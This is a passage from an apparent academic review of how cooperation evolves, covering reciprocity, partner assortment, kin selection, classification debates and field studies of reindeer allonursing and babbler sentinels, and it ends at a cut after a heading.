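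Reciprocity also failed to evolve under two starting conditions that could plausibly have helped it. In some runs, populations began with unconditional helpers and unrelated partners, and helping disappeared before it could become conditional. In others, robots met clones half the time for 1,000 generations and then only random partners, but helping varied too little between robots to be a useful cue. André and Nolfi think reciprocity is more likely to begin where individuals already cooperate a little for selfish reasons and where one partner's cooperation makes the other's more worthwhile, but they did not test this.

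The figure of 15 mutations comes from one kind of network and one task, and reciprocity has evolved in some species. The simulations are better evidence that models leave out the hardest step when they let a single mutation turn a defector into a competent tit-for-tat player.

### Why reciprocity collapses, and how partner assortment protects it

A population that reciprocates may not keep doing so. In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) let mutation produce any strategy that a finite automaton can carry out. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of internal states. Its current state determines whether it cooperates, and its partner's move determines its next state. With repetition alone, the population moved indefinitely between cooperation and defection, and defection was substantially more common.

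*No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes simulations of this kind. The population starts with unconditional defectors. In each generation, individuals form random pairs and play a game of uncertain length, and their chances of having offspring are proportional to their payoffs. A mutation can add a state, delete one, change what the automaton does in a state, or change where a move leads. The number of states has no upper limit, so a series of mutations can turn any automaton into any other.

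Cooperation collapses in these simulations much as it did in Nowak's 2026 simulations. An unconditional cooperator earns the same as the tit-for-tat players around it, so its descendants can become common by chance, and defectors can then invade. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion.

With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.75, for example, a game lasts four rounds on average and two cooperative players earn 8 each. A rare defector earns 3 from a tit-for-tat player and 12 from an unconditional cooperator. If a is the share of unconditional cooperators, the defector averages 3 + 9a, which is more than 8 once a exceeds 5/9. Longer games do not raise this threshold much, and however high w is, defectors can invade once unconditional cooperators make up two thirds of the population.

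Cooperation can return by a similar route. A strategy that defects in the first round and then copies its partner does as well as everyone else in a population of defectors, so it too can spread by chance. A strategy that cooperates twice before it starts copying can then establish lasting cooperation with these players. With the same payoffs, this second strategy can invade once the first makes up about 26% of the population.

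*In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) shows that, with enough repetition, every equilibrium of such a game has a neutral mutant whose spread allows another strategy to invade. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, point out that these neutral routes need not exist if players sometimes make mistakes, because strategies that otherwise behave identically can then earn different payoffs. Even then, a mutant that starts at a disadvantage can spread through the population by chance.

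Van Veelen and colleagues found that a little partner assortment was enough to produce high levels of cooperation in repeated games, mostly through conditional strategies. A simple calculation with the payoffs above, where r has the same meaning as in Van Cleve and Akçay's model, suggests why.

| r | Tit-for-tat spreads among defectors if its share exceeds | Defectors invade if unconditional cooperators exceed |
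|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 78% |
| 1/3 | 0% | never |

Without reciprocity, unconditional help would need r above 1/3 to spread. But even at r = 0.2, tit-for-tat can spread from a single mutant, and unconditional cooperators have to become much more common through drift before defectors can exploit them.

García and van Veelen themselves say that a mechanism for cooperation has to put cooperators "on the receiving end more often", which is the reduction claim stated in terms of who receives help. But reciprocity produces this assortment only while enough individuals discriminate. The assortment shrinks as unconditional cooperators replace tit-for-tat players, even though everyone is still cooperating and nobody is yet worse off. Partner assortment does not depend on anyone's willingness to withhold help, so it remains after that willingness has been lost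 through drift.

More repetition can reduce cooperation when population structure already strongly favours cooperation, because reciprocity can also protect defectors from invasion, according to *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012), a Max Planck Society press release about the work. García's recipe for human cooperation was "a bit of structure and a lot of repetition".

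How often cooperation collapses also depends on mutation. In Nowak's simulations, large well-mixed populations with frequent mutation sustained very high cooperation without partner assortment. His strategies remembered only the previous round, so the results do not contradict those for unlimited automata, but they suggest that collapse can be rare even where it is possible. García and van Veelen likewise argue that how new strategies arise affects the level of cooperation more than the players' cognitive abilities do.

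### Passing help on to strangers

Direct reciprocity can get started in a well-mixed population if enough reciprocators are present, but generalized reciprocity, or passing help on to the next stranger, cannot. Generalized reciprocity requires an animal to remember only whether its last encounter went well, and experiments have found it in Norway rats.

*Assortment and the Evolution of Generalized Reciprocity* (Rankin and Taborsky, 2009) models a population of generalized reciprocators, unconditional cooperators and defectors in which nobody meets the same individual twice. It includes partner assortment r in the same way as the models above. In the donation game, generalized reciprocators resist defectors only if rb > c, and they resist unconditional cooperators only if rb < c. The two conditions cannot both hold, so either defectors or unconditional cooperators can always invade.

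A strategy of passing help on resists defectors only when Hamilton's rule holds, so it does not lower the threshold that unconditional helpers would face. Conditional behaviour can produce assortment in help received only if it depends on who the recipient is, as it does when players respond to a partner's past moves or reputation.

If mutual cooperation brings diminishing returns, generalized reciprocity can be stable, but it still requires partner assortment. For instance, with c = 1, d = −1, r = 0.5 and an even chance of helping in the first round, it is stable only if the benefit is between 3 and 4. Defectors can invade below 3, and unconditional cooperators can invade above 4. Rankin and Taborsky show that without assortment (r = 0), no payoffs, including those of the snowdrift game, make generalized reciprocity stable against both.

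Earlier models in which generalized reciprocity succeeded all had some way of returning help to those who gave it. In a small group, an individual is likely to interact again with someone it has helped, and in a group of two, generalized reciprocity is the same as tit-for-tat. In another model, individuals could leave a group after a partner defected, so reciprocators ended up together.

### Leaving bad partners

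Leaving in this way is a form of partner choice, which lies between direct reciprocity and partner assortment. A tit-for-tat player stops helping a defector but stays with it. An individual that can leave may instead help every partner unconditionally and leave those who do not help in return. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, note that the standard models exclude this because they assume that players' choices do not affect the probability that a pair will meet again.

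A simple model can show how much assortment arises when players can leave their partners. In each round, everyone plays the donation game with a partner. Afterwards, two cooperators stay together with probability 0.9, and all other pairs split up. Players without a partner then pair at random, at no cost, for the next round. Once the number of lasting pairs has settled, the results with b = 3 and c = 1 are as follows.

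| Share of cooperators | Cooperators' partners who cooperate | Defectors' partners who cooperate | Cooperator's payoff per round | Defector's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 24% | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 41% | 7% | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 28% | 4% | −0.15 | 0.11 |

New pairs form at random, so there is no assortment in first meetings. Assortment is strong over all rounds, however, because cooperators stay with cooperative partners while defectors keep returning to a pool that many cooperators have left. The two versions of the reduction claim agree here, since cooperators help in every round and nobody else ever does.

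The advantage depends on how long partnerships between cooperators last. If two cooperators stay together with a probability of only 0.5, then in an evenly divided population 59% of cooperators' partners cooperate, compared with 41% of defectors' partners. That difference is too small to make helping worthwhile. The last row of the table shows that leaving, like tit-for-tat, works poorly for a rare cooperator, which has to help many defectors before it finds another cooperator.

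## How a behaviour works and why it was selected: two questions that classifications mix

Tit-for-tat and leaving a bad partner are both rules for deciding whom to help. A researcher can establish that an animal follows such a rule without knowing why the rule evolved. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave these two questions separate names in an influential 1961 paper. An ultimate explanation concerns why a behaviour exists, and a proximate explanation concerns how it works (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011, *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*).

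Mayr's example was bird migration. The proximate explanation is that shorter days or falling temperatures trigger the behaviour in each bird. The ultimate explanation is that birds that migrated left more offspring than birds that stayed. Both explanations can be true of the same flight. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four things to explain about a behaviour: its mechanism, its development during life, its survival value and its evolutionary history. Biologists usually count mechanism and development as proximate, and survival value and history as ultimate.

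A human example is paying to punish people who do not contribute to a common pot. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* (Vromen 2017) describes an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which 84% of participants did this at least once. Average contributions rose over the rounds, whereas without punishment they usually fall. Dominique de Quervain and colleagues later scanned people's brains and concluded that people get satisfaction from punishing. Critics dispute whether brain scans can identify a motive. Even if people do get satisfaction from punishing, that does not explain why they evolved to enjoy something that costs them money.

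### Motives mistaken for rival explanations

Empathy is a proximate explanation of why people help, and kin selection is an ultimate one, so one does not rule out the other. Parents may feel empathy for a crying child because ancestors who felt it raised more children. A taste for fairness may have spread because fair people attracted more partners. Memory of past partners lets an animal return help, but does not explain why returning help benefits it. Kin recognition lets an animal direct help to relatives, and selection can favour this because relatives share its genes.

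The same confusion affects reciprocal altruism, the theory that costly help can evolve because recipients return it. Some researchers have taken the theory to mean that people help only when they expect to profit. Vromen calls this a mistake, because Robert Trivers, who proposed the theory in 1971, explicitly allowed for generosity, gratitude and moral indignation as motives. Evidence that people help out of gratitude therefore doesn't count against the theory.

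The best-known dispute concerns strong reciprocity, the willingness to reward cooperators and punish free riders at a personal cost. West, El Mouden and Gardner (2011), in *Sixteen common misconceptions about the evolution of cooperation in humans*, accuse its advocates of using a motive to explain why the behaviour evolved. Vromen replies that de Quervain's team was asking what motivates people to punish, and that it cited separate evolutionary models. He is convincing about de Quervain's paper, but he concedes that some experimenters have written as if their results answered both questions.

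### When learning changes selection

Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, agree that the two kinds of explanation are not rivals, but object to the further assumption that processes within an individual's lifetime have no place in an ultimate explanation. Migration suits Mayr's scheme because birds do not change the seasons by migrating. But a peacock's tail evolved because peahens preferred it, and experience partly shapes a peahen's preferences. Explaining why the tail evolved therefore requires explaining how peahens choose.

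Human cooperation may work the same way. If people exclude norm-breakers from shared food and mating, those who absorb norms easily will leave more offspring. Learning and punishment then help explain why this ability evolved, as well as how people come to cooperate. Scott-Phillips and colleagues nevertheless classify cultural transmission as proximate, because they hold that an ultimate explanation must show how a behaviour affects inclusive fitness, which combines an individual's own reproduction with its effects on the reproduction of relatives. Laland and colleagues answer that cultural traits can also spread and improve by being copied. The long refinement of tools, from projectile points to the electric motor, did not depend on differences in inclusive fitness.

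Vromen suggests that the two camps may agree about the facts but disagree about where an explanation should begin. One can start with a society that already has norms and ask which genes spread in it, or start earlier and ask how the norms arose. He prefers to start earlier if culture was the main influence on later genetic evolution.

"Ultimate" is also ambiguous because it can refer either to a trait's history or to its function. *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig* explains that the two can differ because a trait's history need not involve natural selection. In the repeated games described earlier, for example, unconditional cooperators can replace tit-for-tat players by chance alone. In *More on how and why*, a later reply to their critics, Laland and his co-authors accept Haig's proposal to drop the term "ultimate causation" and speak instead of mechanism, function and evolutionary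 history.

André and Nolfi's robots are a reason to take Laland's objection seriously even where there is no culture. Reciprocity did not evolve in them partly because their wiring put a working reciprocator many mutations away from a selfish robot.

### What the five names refer to

Among the names of Nowak's five mechanisms, "direct reciprocity" and "indirect reciprocity" refer to decision rules, "network reciprocity" refers to a population structure, and "kin selection" and "group selection" refer to selective processes. The last two names indicate whose reproduction makes helping advantageous.

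| Mechanism | What the name refers to | What helpers must do | What the population must provide | Why helping can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Selective process | Recognise kin, unless relatives live together | Relatives within reach | Relatives share the gene for helping |
| Direct reciprocity | Decision rule | Help those who helped them | Repeated meetings | Partners return help |
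| Indirect reciprocity | Decision rule | Help those with a good reputation | Information about past conduct | Others help those with a good reputation |
| Network reciprocity | Population structure | Help all neighbours | Lasting neighbours and suitable local competition | Neighbours often share the strategy |
| Group selection | Selective process | Help group members | Groups that grow, split and replace one another | Cooperative groups split more often |

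The name "network reciprocity" is misleading, because nobody in the basic model reciprocates. Kin selection does not require any one decision rule. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) explains that it can operate through kin discrimination, where individuals favour their relatives, or through limited dispersal, where they help all their neighbours, who tend to be relatives. Nowak and colleagues later restricted the term to cases with kin recognition, so the two groups can disagree about whether to call a case kin selection while agreeing about how the behaviour evolved.

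Conversely, selection can favour one decision rule for different reasons. Suppose that b = 3, c = 1 and games last four rounds on average. If half the population plays tit-for-tat, the rest defect and pairs form at random, tit-for-tat players average 3.5 and defectors 1.5. Tit-for-tat does better because many strangers return help. Now suppose that tit-for-tat is very rare, but a fifth of its players' games are with relatives who also play it. Tit-for-tat players then average 0.8, while defectors average almost zero. Tit-for-tat now does better because some partners are relatives who return help. The rule still matters, since unconditional helpers with the same family ties would average −1.6. A tit-for-tat player makes the same decisions with the same partner in both populations, so we could not tell from those decisions why selection favoured the rule.

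### Reindeer that nurse other mothers' calves

A field study of reindeer shows how researchers can investigate decision rules, and how much such a study leaves unanswered about selection. Reindeer mothers sometimes nurse one another's calves, although producing milk takes more energy than any other part of mammalian reproduction. At a research station in northern Finland, Engelhardt, Weladji and colleagues tested three rules that mothers might follow (*Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity*, 2023).

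In 2012, the researchers observed 25 mothers and their calves on 65 days and recorded 1,383 cases of a calf suckling from another mother for at least five seconds. In 2013, they observed two groups of eight mothers on 25 days, one group more closely related than the other, and recorded 113 and 48 such cases. They estimated relatedness from DNA samples.

| Decision rule | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
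| Direct reciprocity | A mother nurses another's calf more often if that mother has nursed hers more often | Found in 2012 but in neither 2013 group |
| Kin discrimination | A mother nurses the calves of closer relatives more often | Not found in any group |
| Generalized reciprocity | A mother whose calf receives more help from anyone gives more help overall | A small effect across both years |

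In the 2012 group, mothers gave a partner about 5% more help for each additional time that partner had helped them. The researchers' model predicted that a mother would help a partner 2.6 times if it had helped her once and 5.3 times if it had helped her 15 times. Engelhardt and colleagues think that 25 days were too few to detect direct reciprocity in 2013, since a mother took 19 days on average to return help to the same partner.

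The correlation does not prove that mothers remember who helped them. Mothers that often stand near each other might nurse each other's calves more without keeping track, and the statistical model did not include proximity. Calves also steal milk, so mothers may not have chosen to give some of the recorded help.

The evidence for generalized reciprocity is weaker still. The researchers had predicted that its effects would fade faster than those of direct reciprocity, and they found that after being helped, a mother helped somebody within 1.1 days on average but took 19.4 days to help the mother that had helped her. But they could not tell which rule lay behind any particular act, so they measured both delays from the same records. The time until a mother helps anyone cannot be longer than the time until she helps one particular mother, so such a gap could appear whatever rule the mothers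 followed.

The mothers differed little in relatedness, which limited the test of kin discrimination. Average relatedness was 0.024 in the closely related group and −0.023 in the other. A negative value means less similar than average for the herd. For comparison, first cousins have a relatedness of 0.125. Engelhardt and colleagues doubt that a wider range would have changed the result, because reindeer mothers rarely associate with relatives during the calving season.

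*Allonursing in reindeer* (2016), an earlier analysis of the two 2013 groups, supported kin selection because the more closely related group did more allonursing. This is compatible with the later finding, since mothers in a group of relatives can benefit their kin by nursing any calf, without favouring their closest relatives. But a comparison of only two groups cannot rule out other reasons for the difference.

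Neither result shows why selection would favour nursing other mothers' calves. Engelhardt and colleagues say there is still no evidence that two females have higher fitness if they nurse each other's young than if they don't. Earlier work on the 2012 herd found that calves gained more mass if other mothers nursed them, but selection also depends on how much nursing them reduces the helper's future reproduction.

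A similar gap may help explain the wider dispute about reciprocity in animals. Carter (2014) notes in *The reciprocity controversy* that most reviews consider reciprocity absent or very rare outside humans, and traces part of the confusion to how the word is defined. But Engelhardt and colleagues cite reports of direct reciprocity in mammals, birds, fish and microorganisms. Researchers who count every species that returns help will find more cases than those who also require evidence that returning help increases lifetime reproduction.

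The rule can also be hard to identify. Military dogs in Switzerland appear to repay the particular partners that helped them, but Engelhardt and colleagues report evidence that this is a by-product of a general tendency to help after being helped.

The reindeer results also bear on assortment, although the study was not designed to measure it. If mothers that give more help also receive more, there is some assortment in help received. Ten extra acts of help received were associated with only about 4% more help given. The researchers attributed this correlation to generalized reciprocity, but it could equally arise if some mothers were more sociable and so gave and received more. For selection to act on it, the differences between mothers would also have to be heritable.

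### Which disputes about assortment remain

Separating the two questions removes some objections to the reduction claim. Cooperation may depend on memory, reputation or empathy and still spread through assortment, if these direct help toward cooperators. The disagreement over whether generalized reciprocity is a mechanism also becomes mostly verbal. Generalized reciprocity is a decision rule, and Rand and Nowak reserve "mechanism" for what makes selection favour such rules. Whether selection favours this rule is still a substantive question.

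Separating the two questions does not settle whether assortment is a cause or only a way of counting fitness, because both sides of that dispute are trying to explain selection. It also does not solve the problem of local competition, which is about selection too.

Culture is a harder case. In the model of Cohen and colleagues, cooperation can spread simply because individuals adopt it more readily than defection. Laland and colleagues' view allows this to be an ultimate explanation of a cultural trait, which would make it a counterexample to the claim that all cooperation mechanisms reduce to assortment. Scott-Phillips and colleagues hold that ultimate explanations concern only genes, in which case the readiness to adopt cooperation is a proximate mechanism that itself needs explaining.

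Even if the claim is limited to genes, assortment may not be that explanation. Readiness to copy others could have spread because it helped people learn useful skills, with costly cooperation as a side effect. If the skills were valuable enough, people who copied readily could have left more offspring without receiving any more help than anyone else.

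## Direct and indirect fitness benefits as a rival classification

Selection can favour a helpful act because it increases the helper's own reproduction, or because it increases the reproduction of others who carry the same gene for helping. West and colleagues sort all explanations of cooperation into these two classes, direct and indirect fitness benefits, and note that a single act can bring both.

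In this classification, direct benefits have two sources. Helpers may share an interest with those they help, as in species where larger groups survive better and an individual gains by helping to raise others' young. Alternatively, punishment, reciprocity or the loss of a good reputation may enforce cooperation. Indirect benefits arise when individuals recognise and favour relatives, when limited dispersal keeps relatives together, or when carriers of a greenbeard gene recognise one another.

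The scheme builds on Hamilton's classification of social acts by their effects on both parties.

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| Actor gains | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| Actor loses | Altruism | Spite |

Gains and losses are absolute changes in an individual's lifetime number of surviving offspring, so doing worse than a neighbour is not in itself a loss. By this standard, Trivers's "reciprocal altruism" is not altruism, because a reciprocator that loses 1 unit of fitness now and gains 3 later has a net gain. Trivers originally measured the loss only over the short term. Hamilton also thought the name was wrong.

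West and colleagues add that an act is cooperation only if selection favours it at least partly because of its effect on the recipient. Elephant dung benefits dung beetles, but that is not why elephants produce it. Similarly, two bacterial species that feed on each other's waste are not cooperating. It would be cooperation if one species evolved to produce extra waste because feeding the other brought it more food in return.

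### One inequality for both classes

*The evolution of cooperation* (Sachs and colleagues, 2004) divided models of cooperation into reciprocation, shared genes and by-products. Lehmann and Keller objected in *The evolution of cooperation and altruism* (2006) that this classification left unclear whether reciprocators raise or lower their own fitness by helping. They built a model that separates the two effects.

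In the model, an individual pays C to produce a benefit B. A fraction f of the benefit returns to the helper and the rest goes to its partner. The partner may return the help later, with a responsiveness ρ that depends on the chance of another round, on memory and on how closely individuals match what they receive. With probability x the partner comes from a class of relatives, whose relatedness is r, and otherwise it is a random member of the population. Selection favours helping when

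[fB + (1 − f)ρB − C] + rx[(1 − f)B + ρ(fB − C)] > 0

The first bracket is the direct effect on the helper's own reproduction, and the rest is the indirect effect on relatives. Lehmann and Keller get their four categories by letting one source of gain act at a time.

| Source of the gain | Condition | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the benefit returns to the helper | fB > C | Direct |
| Partners return help | ρB > C | Direct |
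| Helpers interact with relatives | rxB > C | Indirect |
| Helpers recognise carriers of the same gene | αB > C | Indirect |

Here α is the probability that a carrier identifies another carrier and interacts with it. Reputation fits the second row if knowledge of a partner's record replaces memory.

Lehmann and Keller call help altruism if the direct effect is negative and cooperation if it is positive, whereas West and colleagues use "cooperation" for both. When several sources act together, the label can change although the behaviour does not. Suppose C = 1, f = 0, x = 1, r = 0.25 and ρ = 0.5. With B = 3, the direct effect is 0.5 and the indirect effect about 0.63. With B = 1.6, they are −0.2 and about 0.28. Selection favours helping in both cases, but the same rule of returning help to relatives is altruism when B is below 2 and cooperation when it is above 2.

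Lehmann and Keller sorted 38 influential or original models and found that each fell into at least one of their categories. They later told commentators that they knew of no model of cultural evolution that did not fit. A more recent model by Cohen and colleagues, in which cooperation can spread because individuals adopt it more readily than defection, is difficult to classify. It fits only if being copied counts as reproduction, and then cooperation would have a "direct benefit" even if cooperators had fewer children.

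### Where the five mechanisms fall

| Mechanism | Class | Where the gain comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Indirect | Relatives who carry the gene have more offspring |
| Direct reciprocity | Direct | Partners return the help |
| Indirect reciprocity | Direct | Others help those with a good reputation |
| Network reciprocity | Usually indirect | Neighbours are often relatives |
| Group selection | Indirect, often partly direct | Group members are often relatives, and helpers may share in the group's success |

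Both forms of reciprocity provide direct fitness benefits because helping brings the helper help in return, whether or not its partners carry the same gene. If the partners are relatives, reciprocity provides indirect fitness benefits too.

In the donation game on a network, a cooperator gets no benefit from its own act and its neighbours do not respond to it, so helping has a direct effect of −c. Selection can still favour helping because offspring settle near their parents, which makes neighbours relatives even without kin recognition. Lehmann and Keller add that helpers must be more closely related to those they help than to those they compete with. In their view, researchers who announce a new mechanism for cooperation have usually found a new situation that meets this requirement, such as overlapping generations or a population with room to expand.

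Group models are harder to classify because offspring that stay in their parents' group make its members relatives, but helpers may also benefit from belonging to a more successful group. Lehmann and Keller acknowledge that the two effects are often difficult to separate, because costs and benefits depend on the group's composition and growth.

West and colleagues give an example of how competition between groups can create a direct benefit. Four individuals have one unit of resources each. A lone cooperator puts its unit into a common pot, which is tripled and divided equally among the four. The cooperator ends with 0.75 and its partners with 1.75 each, whereas everyone in a group of four defectors keeps 1. An individual's fitness is its share of its group's resources multiplied by the group's relative success. If relative success is 1 for the group with the cooperator and 0.4 for the group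 of defectors, the cooperator's fitness is 0.125 and that of each individual in the defector group is 0.1. A rare cooperator can therefore invade for its own benefit, although its three partners have a higher fitness, 0.29 each.

### One act, two definitions of altruism

The biologist David Sloan Wilson and others define altruism by comparing members of the same group. They call an act weakly altruistic if it leaves the actor worse off than the others in its group. West and colleagues illustrate the difference with a public goods game for two players. Each starts with a fitness of 1. Cooperating uses up 1 unit of the actor's fitness and produces 3 units, which the pair shares equally.

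| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 1.5 |
| Player defects | 2.5 | 1 |

Cooperating gives the player 0.5 and the partner 1.5, whatever the partner does, so West and colleagues call the act mutually beneficial. But in a mixed pair the cooperator ends up with 1.5 and the defector with 2.5, so the act is altruistic by Wilson's definition.

In the earlier public goods game for four, the same contribution gives the contributor a net loss, so West and colleagues also classify it as altruism. In a group of three, the contributor breaks even. Wilson uses the same label in all these cases, because a cooperator always has a lower payoff than the defectors in its group.

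West and colleagues argue that a gene spreads by outperforming the rest of the breeding population, not only the individuals its carriers meet. In the two-player game, with random pairing and equal numbers of each type, cooperators average 2.25 and defectors 1.75, so cooperation spreads even though cooperators do worse than defectors in every mixed pair.

An act labeled "mutual benefit" does not always spread, however, because cooperators decline if every pair contains exactly one of them, as in the earlier groups of four. Hamilton's rule predicts this decline if it includes the negative relatedness between partners. With r = −1, the direct gain of 0.5 minus the 1.5 given to the partner equals −1, the difference in payoff between the cooperator and its partner. "Mutual benefit" correctly describes the act's effect on both players, but predicting whether it spreads also requires knowing who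 meets whom.

### Two ends of the same flow of help

Fletcher and Doebeli object to the claim by West and colleagues that direct benefits explain mutually beneficial cooperation and indirect benefits explain altruism. They argue that the two classes are two ways of counting the same help, at the donor or at the recipient, and so cannot be different causes. They add that direct benefits must also explain altruism, since carriers of an altruistic gene must have more offspring than non-carriers.

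Part of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "direct". West and colleagues define an individual's direct fitness as the reproduction that results from its own behaviour. Fletcher and Doebeli include all of the individual's reproduction, even the part due to help from others. West and colleagues call that total "neighbour-modulated fitness".

Consider unconditional help between siblings with b = 3 and c = 1. One method counts the effects of the help an actor gives. The actor loses 1 and its sibling gains 3, which is weighted by relatedness to give 1.5. The other method counts the effects on each individual's own fitness. Carriers of the gene for helping lose 1 by helping and receive 1.5 more from others than non-carriers do. Both methods give a total of 0.5, and in both the actor loses 1 by its own act. The objection therefore holds against treating the 1.5 as two separate causes,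 but it does not remove the distinction between acts that repay the actor and acts that do not.

The two measures usually agree. Birch, in *Hamilton's Two Conceptions of Social Fitness*, argues that Hamilton's case for their equivalence assumes that effects on fitness add up in a certain way ("weak additivity") and that actors control the effects attributed to them ("actor's control"). If weak additivity fails, neither measure is suitable in its original form.

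Lehmann and Keller answered an earlier version of the objection in 2006. Fletcher and Doebeli, in a commentary on Lehmann and Keller's paper, had accused Sachs and colleagues of confusing an accounting technique with a mechanism. Lehmann and Keller replied in *Synergy, partner choice and frequency dependence* that the strength of inclusive fitness theory is that it provides both. Their reply doesn't show why an accounting technique should identify a cause.

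Lehmann and Keller were more persuasive about particular models. In Fletcher and Zwick's model, altruism evolves in randomly formed groups, and Fletcher and Doebeli offered it as an example of altruism between nonrelatives. But the groups reproduce for several generations before they mix, so their members soon include relatives. Lehmann and Keller showed that helping could not evolve in the model if relatives were prevented from interacting. This is evidence that kinship is a cause in the model, and it is compatible with the assortment account, since keeping relatives apart also removes the extra help that helpers receive.

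In their reply, Lehmann and Keller also narrow the dispute by saying that three of their four categories explicitly depend on assortment. The exception is help that benefits the helper without any response from its partner, and they deny that this exception extends to altruism. Bonuses for mutual cooperation can favour help without assortment, but they define such help as cooperation because it raises the helper's own fitness.

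### Altruism as whatever needs assortment

Rosas concludes that Fletcher and Doebeli have changed the concept of altruism. He interprets their approach as treating a cooperative behaviour as altruistic whenever it needs positive assortment between altruists to evolve. Reciprocity and weak altruism then count as genuine altruism. West and colleagues, by contrast, exclude reciprocity and count weak altruism only when the helper suffers a net loss.

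Tit-for-tat fits this definition if the assortment is in help received. Weak altruism fits less well because it can spread even when pairing is random. It needs assortment only if we count the share of the benefit that a cooperator gives itself, as Fletcher and Doebeli do when they write their condition in the form of Hamilton's rule.

Such a definition would also weaken the reduction claim. If altruism means behaviour that needs assortment to evolve, then "altruism needs assortment" is true by definition. The older definition leaves the question open, because researchers can find out whether an act lowers the actor's lifetime reproduction without first knowing what made the act spread. Fletcher and Doebeli's argument for strong altruism does not need the new definition, since they define strong altruism by the payoff from the helper's own act.

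### What each classification is good for

The direct–indirect distinction is most useful for predicting what happens when an experimenter changes one individual's behaviour. The table compares unconditional help between siblings with tit-for-tat between random partners, with b = 3 and c = 1 in both cases. In the tit-for-tat case, half the population plays tit-for-tat, the other half always defects, and games last four rounds on average.

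| Experimental change | Siblings who always help | Tit-for-tat players |
|---|---|---|
| None | Helpers lead defectors by 0.5 | Helpers lead defectors by 2 |
| One helper has to defect throughout | It gains 1 | It loses 2 on average |
| Everyone gets a random partner | Helpers trail by 1 | Helpers still lead by 2 |
| The benefit of each act goes to a random individual | Helpers trail by 1 | Helpers trail by 2.5 |

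Direct and indirect benefits differ in what happens when one helper is forced to defect. A sibling saves the cost of helping and still receives help, while a tit-for-tat player loses its partner's help. The assortment account leaves out this difference in whether the help an individual receives depends on its own behavior. However, it correctly predicts that both kinds of helper would do worse than defectors if benefits were redirected so that helpers no longer received more help than defectors. The distinction between direct and indirect benefits leaves out this shared dependence on who receives the help.

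The class of direct benefits is too broad to predict what happens if each partner's share goes to someone else. It includes both reciprocity and the two-player public goods game, but cooperators in that game would keep their lead of 0.5 after this change. Lehmann and Keller's four categories separate the two cases. Nowak's five mechanisms are more useful for deciding which features of a population to change, because his rules are stated in terms of features such as the number of neighbours or the chance of meeting again.

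None of these labels is enough by itself to predict whether a trait will spread. Indirect benefits do support the qualitative prediction that help that reduces the helper's own fitness should go mainly to relatives. Birch and Okasha report ample confirmation of this in microbes, insects and vertebrates.

Counting the effects an actor causes also suits questions about what a behaviour is for. If selection favours feeding a sibling because the sibling then reproduces more, raising the sibling's reproduction is part of the behaviour's function. The extra help received by carriers of a gene for this behaviour explains why the gene spreads, but feeding a sibling does not cause the giver to receive more help.

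Fletcher and Doebeli warn against taking this view of the actor too far, because altruists generally do not control whether their help reaches other altruists. They treat the interaction environment as a product of population structure. Rosas argues that altruists' own traits control assortment and evolve alongside altruism. His description suits individuals that leave uncooperative partners, while Fletcher and Doebeli's is more accurate for an unconditional helper on a network, whose neighbours resemble it because of where earlier offspring settled.

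## Cooperation that needs no assortment

An act that leaves the actor better off can spread even if the others it helps give nothing back. Many proposed counterexamples to the reduction claim are of this kind: by-product benefits, the snowdrift game and, once cooperation is common, the stag hunt. Mutualism between species raises a different difficulty for the claim, because the partners share no genes.

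### By-product benefits

A by-product benefit is one that an individual gives others while serving its own interest. An animal that joins a flock to lower its own risk of being eaten also lowers its neighbours' risk. *Game theory in biology* uses the term by-product mutualism for such cases, which can involve several species. According to EvoLudo, an online tutorial on evolutionary games, a well-mixed population ends up cooperating fully from any starting point if cooperating is the better choice whatever others do.

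Keeping watch for predators looks more like a sacrifice. In many birds and mammals, one member of a group climbs to a high perch, stops feeding and calls if a predator approaches. Ostreiher and Heifetz (2017), in *The sentinel behaviour of Arabian babbler floaters*, studied whether sentinels keep watch when they have no group to protect. They observed 38 Arabian babblers in Israel that had once belonged to groups but now lived alone in other groups' territories. They watched each bird for 12 hours and compared its behaviour with 12 hours of records from its time in a group.

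All 38 still acted as sentinels, keeping watch for 8.4 minutes an hour, compared with 11.3 minutes when they had groupmates. In both situations they gave about one series of alarm calls for every 15 minutes of watching. Ostreiher and Heifetz conclude that sentinels act at least partly for their own benefit, and they suggest that the calls are mainly signals to the predator.

The lone birds may have kept up a habit that selection had favoured in groups, since only about 1–4% of the population lives alone. But perching on a treetop exposes a lone bird to the territory's owners, who chase intruders away, so the habit would put it at a serious disadvantage. Birds in groups may have spent the extra three minutes an hour helping groupmates, but most of the difference came from dominant birds, which may have been looking out for rivals.

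Pilgrim, Bate and colleagues (2026) report in *Many-eyes and sentinels in selfish and cooperative groups* that evidence from other species is mixed. Their model shows that the presence of a sentinel alone cannot settle whether a group is cooperating or selfish. If an animal loses a lot by moving to a vantage point but little by staying there, the most efficient arrangement is for one or a few animals to do all the watching. Selfish animals that adjust to one another's behaviour can end up doing the same, because one gains by climbing up and the rest then do better to keep feeding.

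A purely selfish sentinel does not count as a cooperator under West and colleagues' definition, just as an elephant whose dung feeds beetles does not, so it is not a counterexample to a claim about cooperation.

### Pseudo-reciprocity

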